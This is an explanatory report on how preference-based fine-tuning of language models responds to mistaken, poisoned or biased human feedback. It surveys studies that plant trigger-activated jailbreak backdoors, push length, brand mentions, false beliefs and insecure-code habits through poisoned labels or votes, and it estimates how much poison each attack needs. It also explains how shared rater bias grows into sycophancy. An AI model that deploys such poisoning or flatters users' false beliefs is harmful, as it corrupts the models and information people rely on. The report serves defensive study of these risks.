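# Robustness of preference-based fine-tuning to poisoned or biased human feedback

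## How preference-based fine-tuning works and where feedback can be wrong

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model according to people's judgements of its answers. This happens late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a large body of text and, usually, has trained on example answers ("supervised fine-tuning"). Much of what people want from an assistant, such as tact or a sensible length, is hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognise, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

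The training procedure does not distinguish good judgements from bad ones. If people misclick, lie, or share a preference for confident but wrong answers, the model shifts towards the answers they chose. The size of the shift depends on the kind of error and on how often the developer repeats the training.

Suppose a developer retrains an assistant every week. Each week, the developer collects 10,000 comparisons of the current version's answers, trains the assistant on them, releases the new version, and measures it on a probe set of 500 fixed prompts that are never used in training. Collecting data on this scale is ordinary. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks of roughly weekly updates. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected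 more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

### From a judgement to a score

Anthropic's raters chatted with a model, saw two replies at every turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. A label flip occurs when the wrong answer is recorded as the winner.

Many developers then train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score $r(x,y)$. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

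$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each pair raises the score of the answer labeled better and lowers the other's, with a weight equal to the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite outcome. Suppose the better answer already leads by 2. A correct label then has a weight of 0.12, and a flipped label has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. A bad label can therefore still move the scores of a confident reward model, and the good labels counteract it only because there are more of them.

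A thumbs up or down rates a single answer rather than comparing two. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such signals in social chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained classifiers to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or keep talking, and used the predictions to select examples for further training. The signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and the main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers.

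### From a score to a new policy

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Simply maximising the score would push it towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost on the policy's KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from an earlier model, the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

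$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The new policy is the old one reweighted by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$, and the same exponential applies to errors in the score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, overrating one answer by 0.2 multiplies its odds relative to any other answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

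Nobody can list every possible answer, so developers approach this optimum by reinforcement learning. PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers from the current policy, scores them and makes those that score better than expected more likely, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a probability too far in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping but compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers sampled for the same prompt. This comparison cancels errors that raise every score for a prompt equally, but not errors that favour some answers over others.

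The penalty can be very weak in practice. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that strength, the exact optimum is far more extreme than anything a normal run reaches, so the length of the run presumably limited the model's change more than the penalty did.

Anthropic also split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while monitoring the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Meta saw a similar problem in production. Version 12 of its chat model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and in a test on real users the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting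 the reward model, which can happen even if no rater makes a mistake. Comparing scores from two halves of the data, as Anthropic did, also can't detect a bias that the raters share, because both halves come from the same raters.

### Training without a separate reward model

DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the score through the policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

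$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The gradient weights pairs the same way as before. A pair gets the most weight when the policy's implied scores rank the two answers in the opposite order to the label, as happens when the label on an easy question is flipped.

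KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs at all, only a mark of good or bad on each answer, which makes it a natural fit for thumbs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed the idea that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With $\rho = \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

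The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy, and the weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data split each preference pair into two examples with separate good or bad labels.

DPO and KTO weight implausible labels very differently. If the policy already contradicts a label by 4 on the logistic scale, DPO gives the pair 98% of the maximum weight, while KTO gives the labelled response about 7%. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's low weight a protection against mislabelled data, but note that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

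When raters disagree, DPO's exact optimum can still favour the answer that most of them rejected. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum gives B the higher probability whenever the reference policy favoured B by more than about 58 to 1. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference model as well as on the feedback.

### Repeating the training in rounds

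A round is one cycle of collecting feedback, training on it and releasing the updated model. Developers repeat it because old comparisons are of little use for judging the better answers that a newer model gives. The pace varies widely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, and Meta's chat models went through 15 versions in a little over a year. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that Cursor Tab, a code completion product that handles over 400 million requests a day, completes a round in 1.5 to 2 hours.

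An old error can survive into a new round by several paths. One is the data. Bai and colleagues trained a fresh model every round, but on new comparisons mixed with all the earlier ones. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on every comparison to date and used only the latest batches for DPO. Another path is the policy itself, wherever a developer continues from last week's model. A third is the reference policy, and here practice differs:

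- Bai and colleagues measured the KL penalty from the initial policy.
- *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) takes the model at the start of each stage as the reference for training, but keeps the original base model as the reference for evaluation.
- Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints.
- *ATLAS* (2026) argues that a fixed reference goes out of date over a long run, and replaces it only after a check on a random sample of the current round's data. A fault that runs through all of that data would presumably pass.

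With a fixed reference, the exact solution after round $T$ is a policy proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r_T/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model, so only the latest scores $r_T$ affect it. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, and each round reaches its optimum, the scores add up and the policy is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp((r_1 + \dots + r_T)/\beta)$. A constant overrating of 0.02, with $\beta$ at 0.1, then multiplies an answer's odds by 1.2 after one round and by 7.4 after ten. Real improvements add up in the same way, which is a good reason to move the reference.

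There is limited experimental evidence that errors build up over rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the reference model each round and flipping 10% of the labels at random. Quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the fall to noise passed from one reference model to the next, but every round used the same training prompts, so overtraining could explain part of it.

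The policy from one round writes the answers that people judge in the next, so the comparisons also change between rounds. In the data for *Llama 2*, the share of near-ties rose sharply as the model improved. Anthropic's reward model matched the human choice 74% of the time on Anthropic's earliest data and 67% of the time on answers from later models. A slight bias affects near-ties most. A bias of 0.2 on the score scale raises the chance that people choose the favored answer from 50% to 55% when the two answers are otherwise even, but only from 95% to 96% when they already clearly prefer that answer.

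### Random mistakes, poisoned feedback and systematic bias

Tired or hurried raters make random mistakes independently of one another, so the mistakes largely cancel. Suppose 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's 10,000 weekly labels are random flips. Where 88% of careful raters would choose answer A, 80% of the recorded labels do. The score gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4 but keeps its sign, and more data makes the estimate of it more precise. The visible signs are disagreement among raters and slower improvement on a probe set than there should be. Mistakes are less likely to cancel when there are few labels, so on a topic that comes up a dozen times a week, two or three flips can decide the result.

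Poisoned feedback is feedback that someone gives or alters on purpose to change the trained model's behaviour. The errors do not cancel out, because the attacker chooses them to reinforce each other. A hundred poisoned pairs are 1% of the week's data, but if they all concern one product that only 150 comparisons mention that week, they make up two thirds of the feedback on it. Overall agreement between raters would hardly change, and a 500-prompt probe set with the same mix of topics would contain only seven or eight prompts about the product. The probe set may contain no relevant prompts if the attacker's aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt.

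Systematic bias is an error that points the same way across many judgements, whether or not anyone intends it. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work, because few of them clicked the links. Raters can also favour longer answers or flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. In a Bradley-Terry model, the bias adds a bonus to the score of every answer with the favoured feature, and more data only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise. The bias is hard to notice because raters agree with each other and the reward model accurately predicts new labels, which share the same bias. It shows up only when answers are checked against an outside standard, such as a script that tests the links.

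The last two categories overlap because one is defined by intent and the other by the direction of the errors. For example, an attacker who pushes feedback the same way on every topic also produces a systematic bias.

Agreement rates alone can't distinguish random errors from a shared bias. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the raters on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. That rate would result if both groups made independent random errors about 25% of the time, or if the researchers made no errors and a shared bias led the raters to choose wrongly in 37% of cases. The largest reward model, trained only on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement came from random errors that averaged out.

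### Who can alter what

| Party | Can alter | Depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The choice of winner, often the prompt, sometimes a rewritten answer | Which answers appear, and whether the label counts |
| Ordinary user | Their own prompts, thumbs, and whether the conversation goes on | Whether the conversation enters training at all |
| Dataset contributor | Prompt, both answers and label together | Whether a developer adopts the dataset, and for how long |
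| Platform operator | Sampling, instructions, filters, stored labels, training settings, release | Little, short of an outside audit |

A single paid rater can supply a large share of the feedback. When Anthropic reviewed its workforce, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. In the running example, that would be 400 comparisons a week from one person. A user of a product with millions of users supplies a far smaller share, unless that user controls many accounts.

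People who contribute to a preference dataset may never have contact with the developer who uses it. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists several public datasets, including one of 385,000 preferences. Such data can stay in use for a long time. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source preference pairs and kept them in the data mixture throughout.

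An operator can bias a model through its instructions to raters, without changing any labels. When Anthropic collected data on harmful requests, it asked raters to pick the more harmful of two answers in order to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. The raters followed this instruction, but the resulting data gave the model examples of what to avoid and very few of good replies to difficult requests. Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything even slightly sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure.

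## How much poisoned feedback it takes to change a model

In published experiments, the share of poisoned data that changed a language model's behaviour ranges from 0.5% to 25%. Most of this variation comes from differences in what the attacker could alter and what the attacker wanted. An attacker who writes whole preference pairs has more control than one who can only flip labels, and getting a model to praise one company takes less poisoned data than making it harmful on every subject. Results also depend on whether the reward model or the policy is measured, because a policy can still behave well when the reward model used to train it is badly wrong.

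### Backdoors in the reward model and in the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an attacker who works as a rater. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better, hoping that the finished model will obey any harmful request containing the trigger. They simulated this by altering a random share of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

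When trained on unpoisoned data, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. On prompts with the trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut this accuracy to 42.5%. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28%, and poisoning 10% lowered it little further. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 74% at every level of poisoning, so a standard accuracy test would not have detected the attack.

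The finished chat model was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO, collected its answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. The backdoor appeared at both model sizes only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, some 2,100 conversations.

The tenfold difference may arise because a reward model only has to rank two existing answers, whereas PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only after the policy has produced one, which a model tuned on harmless examples seldom does. PPO also used the reward model's training prompts, so more poison meant more triggered prompts on which the policy could produce harmful answers and be rewarded for them. At 3% poisoning, the attack worked if PPO went through the prompts twice, though less strongly. It also worked at 3% when every poisoned conversation concerned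 murder, but the resulting model gave harmful answers mainly on that topic.

The 5% figure could be too low or too high for a real developer. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the raters' prompts. If a developer ran PPO on separate prompts, the model wouldn't train on prompts containing the trigger, which would presumably raise the amount of poisoned feedback an attacker needs. But the simulated attacker used old conversations from Anthropic's models and couldn't write prompts suited to the model under attack, so a real attacker might need less.

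### Longer answers and favourable mentions

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model give everyone longer answers. They flipped 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset of 330,000 pairs, trained a reward model on the result, and used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts.

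The choice of which labels to flip made a large difference. A cruder attack that chose at random among the flips that would reward length reached 74 tokens and 57%. It also had a larger side effect, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the carefully chosen flips. But choosing carefully required access to the whole dataset, which a single rater would not normally have, and it brought no clear advantage when Wang and colleagues flipped only 1% of the labels.

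Another of their trials rewarded exclamation marks. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the frequency of exclamation marks in answers from 1.7% to 76%, a far bigger change than the one in length. This may be because the length attack had to overcome a preference for shorter answers, since the clean reward model preferred the longer answer in only 41.5% of test pairs. Few safety judgements are likely to depend on punctuation, so the exclamation mark attack probably had less to overcome.

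The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contributes to public datasets, so can write whole preference pairs. The attacker aims to make a model mention one of six names, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a favourable or an unfavourable way. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (1%), and 2,000 pairs to another of 44,000 (4.6%). The poisoned data entered training twice, because they used the winning answers for supervised fine-tuning and the pairs to train the reward model. They then ran three rounds of a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which they sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model on it.

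An attack counted as successful if the wanted mentions became more frequent with each repetition and ended up in at least 10% of answers. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts at favourable mentions, the name appeared in at least 95% of the model's answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3%. People would soon notice an assistant that brings up Coca-Cola in almost every conversation, so these results are better evidence of how strongly the poison acts than of whether it could stay hidden.

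Much of the effect came from poisoning two stages at once. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's answers, few of the selected answers mentioned the name until most of the candidates did. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would work only if the language model already mentioned the name in more than about 5% of its samples. A developer who takes the data for the two stages from different sources therefore makes this attack considerably harder.

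### Whether DPO is easier to poison than PPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, including any poisoned ones. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr in three models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same Anthropic data. They conclude that 0.5% of the pairs is enough to poison DPO, while poisoning PPO takes at least 4%.

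The 0.5% figure for DPO and the 4% to 5% figure for PPO come from different kinds of attack, which makes them harder to compare. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr's work, where the poisoned pairs were a random sample. DPO also needed 4% to 5% with a random sample. It needed 0.5% when the attacker used a model already trained on the clean data to pick pairs for their influence on training. Such picks transfer poorly between models. Among the most influential 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

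The effect at 0.5% also depended on the number of passes over the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to 200 triggered prompts from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of pairs poisoned and those pairs chosen for their influence, the rating was 2.1 after two passes and 3.4 after five. With randomly chosen pairs, the ratings were 2.0 and 2.3. With 4% poisoned, the pairs chosen for influence raised the rating to 4.2 after two passes. For Mistral, the trigger lowered the answers' scores from a clean reward model by 1.6 points with 0.5% poisoned and by 4.6 points with 1%, both after five passes. So 0.5% looks like the point where a well-informed attack starts to work.

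DPO and PPO may still differ in how easily they are poisoned. Choosing which pairs to poison made the attack on DPO much more effective, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained little with PPO by selecting the conversations with the largest gap in harmfulness. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two steps, first learning a reward and then a policy, weaken an efficient attack. None of these studies compared DPO and PPO using the same poisoned pairs and the same number of passes over the data, so this remains a guess.

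Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. To make the model harmful on ordinary prompts, an attacker had to flip the labels on about 25% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, which had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random. A trigger helps because it separates the poisoned pairs from the honest ones. Without it, every honest label on a harmful request counteracts the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical in a real setting and recommend that developers check the prompts in their data for tampering.

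### What ordinary users' votes changed

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user can do with prompts and votes alone. The user has to get the model to produce a false statement before voting for it. Getting the statement turned out to be easy, as GPT-5 produced it in 43% of 150 attempts, but Hillel and colleagues did not then train GPT-5.

The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, a method that learns from single votes. They simulated the attacker's votes and mixed them with feedback from a public dataset. The mixture usually had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

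They measured the result with two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, or between safe and unsafe code. In the second, it answered an open question, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed signs of the planted claim. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o in all the final cases they checked.

| What the poison favoured | Poisoned examples | Poisoned option in a forced choice | Poisoned answers to open questions |
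|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, inserted straight into the training data | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| An invented animal, through votes | 200 of 2,000 | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No lasting change |
| False financial news, through votes | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) | No lasting change |
| A false claim, through many more votes | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not tested | 16% |
| Code that skips a security check, through votes | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
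| An invented animal, through votes, with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

In the best-known result, the rate at which Zephyr chose the false statement rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. A model that chose at random between two statements would be wrong 50% of the time. At 51%, Zephyr had therefore lost its ability to reject the false statement but had no real preference for it, while at 65% it mildly preferred the false statement.

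The votes had almost no effect when the prompt did not include the false statement. Hillel and colleagues tried mixtures of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned, and the model reverted to its earlier knowledge when asked open questions about the animal and the financial news. False answers appeared only with 5,000 poisoned examples, half of all the data, and then in 16% of cases.

Part of this gap may come from the training settings. For the open questions, Hillel and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes over the data, because stronger training made the model collapse. But false claims inserted directly into the training data reached 93% on open questions, so the test could detect a planted belief. The more likely reason is that the attacker's votes came with unusual prompts, and what the model learned applied mostly to those prompts.

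For facts, the evidence from Hillel and colleagues supports the conclusion that a few hundred votes can weaken a small model's resistance to a falsehood that someone else presents to it. This is narrower than their claim that one user can make lasting changes to a model's knowledge for everyone. Weaker resistance would still matter in a product that asks a model to choose between statements, such as one that ranks search results. They trained each model only once, so the experiments do not establish whether the change would last through another round of honest feedback.

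Insecure code is the exception, and probably the most worrying result. After 200 poisoned votes, Zephyr left out the security check in 60% of its solutions, even though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model already knew how to write the code both ways, and the votes only had to change which one it used by default. If so, ordinary users' votes are more dangerous for habits and recommendations than for facts. These habits and recommendations include brand preferences, the choice of a software library, and whether to add a warning.

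Hillel and colleagues used DPO on the same data and report an effect of 11% in the forced choice, measured relative to the model before tuning, and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but the forced-choice effect is several times smaller than KTO's. The result supports their view that the weakness isn't peculiar to one loss function, but it also suggests that the choice of loss function can greatly change the size of the effect.

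KTO did worse here even though Ethayarajh and colleagues expected it to protect against mislabelled data. That protection works only once the policy has moved away from the reference policy, in the direction opposite to the label. The two policies are identical at the start of training, so every label gets full weight. If the rest of the data is unrelated to the planted claim, the policy never moves against the claim and the protection never takes effect.

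### Whether the number or the share of bad examples matters

A developer can protect a model by collecting additional honest feedback if an attack's success depends on the share of feedback that is poisoned. This won't help if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, in which case a large product with many users is as easy to attack as a small one.

Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false financial news. One hundred poisoned votes had a statistically significant effect. When they mixed those votes with 10,000 clean examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% for an unpoisoned model. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while the clean examples mostly concern other things and don't push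 it back.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. However, they poisoned documents and example answers rather than preference labels, which might behave differently.

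Rando and Tramèr had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion for PPO. Two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the model to more poisoned prompts. They took this as a sign that the share matters more. But the second pass only repeated prompts the model had already seen, and Rando and Tramèr never changed the size of the dataset. The number of distinct poisoned prompts therefore always rose with their share, so the result can't separate the effects of the two.

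A theoretical result suggests that more clean data should make a model harder to poison. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that to mislead offline training (training on a fixed dataset) by adding preference pairs, an attacker must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. With twice as much honest data, the attacker would then need twice as many poisoned pairs.

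Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed label flips under DPO, and their formula helps to explain why the experiments and the proof seem to disagree. They study log-linear policies, in which every answer has a fixed list of numerical features $\psi(x,y)$ and training only adjusts a list of weights $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)\big)$$

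Let $\Delta\psi$ be the features of the winning answer minus those of the losing one, and let $m$ be the margin by which the policy's implied scores favor the winning answer. The pair contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$ to the gradient of the DPO loss. Flipping the label changes this contribution to $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$. Because $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, the flip adds $\beta\,\Delta\psi$ to the gradient, however confident the policy has become.

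The length of each feature list is at most 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. Now let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient that the clean data produce at the policy the attacker wants. It measures how strongly those data pull the model away from that policy. Training can settle there only if the flips cancel the pull, which gives a minimum for the number of flips $k$:

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

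The clean pull is a sum over all the clean pairs, plus a fixed penalty for moving the weights. If many clean pairs favour the behaviour that the attacker wants to remove, doubling their number roughly doubles the pull. The attacker then needs about twice as many flips, so the poisoned share of the data matters. But a clean pair adds nothing to the pull if the attacker's policy and the honest policy agree on it equally strongly. A developer could collect a million such pairs without raising the minimum number of poisoned examples needed, and then only the number of poisoned examples matters. The useful measure is therefore the number of bad labels relative to the number of honest labels on the same behaviour.

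This fits the experiments fairly well. Adding 10,000 clean examples did not protect Hillel and colleagues' model, because general feedback contains few judgements on invented financial headlines. Honest labels across the whole dataset contradicted Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack without a trigger, which required poisoning 25% of the data. Honest labels contradicted their triggered attack much less, and it required poisoning 0.5% to 5%.

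Several assumptions separate the proofs from the experiments:

- Yang and colleagues, like Nika and colleagues, consider an attacker who wants a particular complete policy, with the right probability for every answer. Hillel and colleagues only asked whether one behaviour became more common.
- The theory lets training run until it reaches the optimum, where opposing clean pairs have their full effect. Hillel and colleagues made a single pass for the forced-choice tests.
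- With fixed features, it is clear which pairs bear on a behaviour. A neural network also changes its features during training, so an honest label on one topic can affect another, and so can a poisoned one.
- The formula gives a minimum. Yang and colleagues assume that a successful set of flips exists, but an attacker who can only flip existing labels may find that no combination works.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models with a smaller $\beta$ were easier to poison, since they could move further from the reference policy. The formula seems to imply the opposite, because a smaller $\beta$ gives each flip less force. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues hold the pull from the clean pairs fixed when they reason about $\beta$, but in practice that pull shrinks as $\beta$ does.

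A large dataset can even help an attacker who sees all of it. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the fewest label flips that would produce a given reward model. A reward model that scores answers on a few thousand fixed features learns only a few thousand numbers from its labels. If there are many more labels than features, many different sets of flips produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. Kusaka and colleagues proved upper and lower limits on the minimum number of flips under ideal conditions, in which the attacker knows the reward model's structure and can freely adjust the probability of each label.

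In practice, the method reduced the number of flipped labels only modestly. The experiments used three models trained with DPO and started from the length attack by Wang and colleagues, with 5% of labels flipped. The method removed between 8% and 30% of the flips on datasets of about 74,000 and 161,000 pairs, but none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. Some of the larger reductions also weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the original flips made one model's answers 55% longer, while the reduced set made them only 27% longer.

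### What 100 hostile comparisons in 10,000 would do

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 comparisons in one week of the running example are hostile. In absolute terms, that is fewer than most of these experiments used. The closest results suggest the following:

| The attacker's goal | Closest result | What to expect from 100 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor for any harmful request, through a reward model and PPO | Rando and Tramèr: 1% (about 425 conversations) misled the reward model but not the policy | Possible damage to the reward model, probably none that users could trigger |
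| The same backdoor, through DPO | Pathmanathan and colleagues: little or no effect with about 43 pairs, a moderate one with about 212 picked for influence | Little from random pairs; some risk if the attacker can see the data and training makes several passes |
| Longer answers to everyone | Wang and colleagues: 36% longer with 5% of labels flipped | A small change at most |
| Favourable mentions of a brand | Baumgärtner and colleagues: usually successful at 1%, but with 3,500 pairs and two poisoned stages | Uncertain: the same share, but a thirty-fifth of the number |
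| Belief in a false claim that few others discuss | Hillel and colleagues: 73% in a forced choice with 100 votes among 10,000 clean examples | More errors when the model has to choose between statements, little change in free answers |
| An insecure coding habit | Hillel and colleagues: 60% of solutions with 200 votes in 2,000 | Plausible, but untested at this number and share |

These are rough guides because the models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant probably has today. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to be much evidence about larger models.

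The Bradley-Terry model gives a more exact estimate for a choice between two kinds of answer. Suppose that 88% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, a score gap of 2, and that all 100 hostile comparisons favour B. If all 9,900 honest comparisons that week concerned the same choice, the gap would shrink only to 1.92. With 1,500 honest comparisons, it would shrink to about 1.55, and A would still score well above B.

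With only 50 honest comparisons, as for the rarely mentioned product in the earlier example, the labels would favour B by 106 to 44. The gap would change from 2 to about −0.9, and training would teach the assistant to prefer B. The preference reverses whenever the question has fewer than about 130 honest comparisons. If the attacker could flip existing labels instead of adding new ones, each flip would remove a vote for A and add one for B, so 100 flips could reverse the preference on a question with up to about 260 comparisons in total.

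This calculation treats each question separately, but a real reward model also learns from related questions. This may protect a rare topic if honest raters judge similar products, or it may spread the damage to those products. The calculation also covers only one week. If the attacker continued for a year and the developer kept all the old data, hostile comparisons would still make up 1% of the total, but there would be 5,200 of them.

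## How a bias shared by raters grows during training

Honest raters who share a preference can change a model as much as an attacker can. In the running example, suppose that 1,000 of one week's 10,000 comparisons are between an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief and one that corrects it. Unbiased raters would consider the two equally good and pick each kind about 500 times. If the raters instead pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the bias changes only about 100 labels. Training can turn this bias into strong sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false.

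### From a mild preference to a strong habit

The reward model turns the raters' preference into a difference in scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405, so agreeing answers score that much higher than equally good answers that correct the user.

Reinforcement learning then uses this bonus to raise the probability of agreeing. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the exact solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.405/0.2} = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6. If the reference policy agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time, its odds of agreeing were 1 to 9. Training raises those odds to 7.6 to 9, so the new policy agrees about 46% of the time.

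With $\beta$ at 1, training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' own odds of 1.5, and the habit grows only from 10% to 14%. A smaller $\beta$ raises the raters' odds to a higher power. The following table gives the share of answers that agree with a mistaken user after training, starting from 10%:

| How often raters pick the agreeing answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
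|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12% | 14% | 23% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 20% | 46% | 87% |
| 70% | 21% | 38% | 88% | 99.8% |

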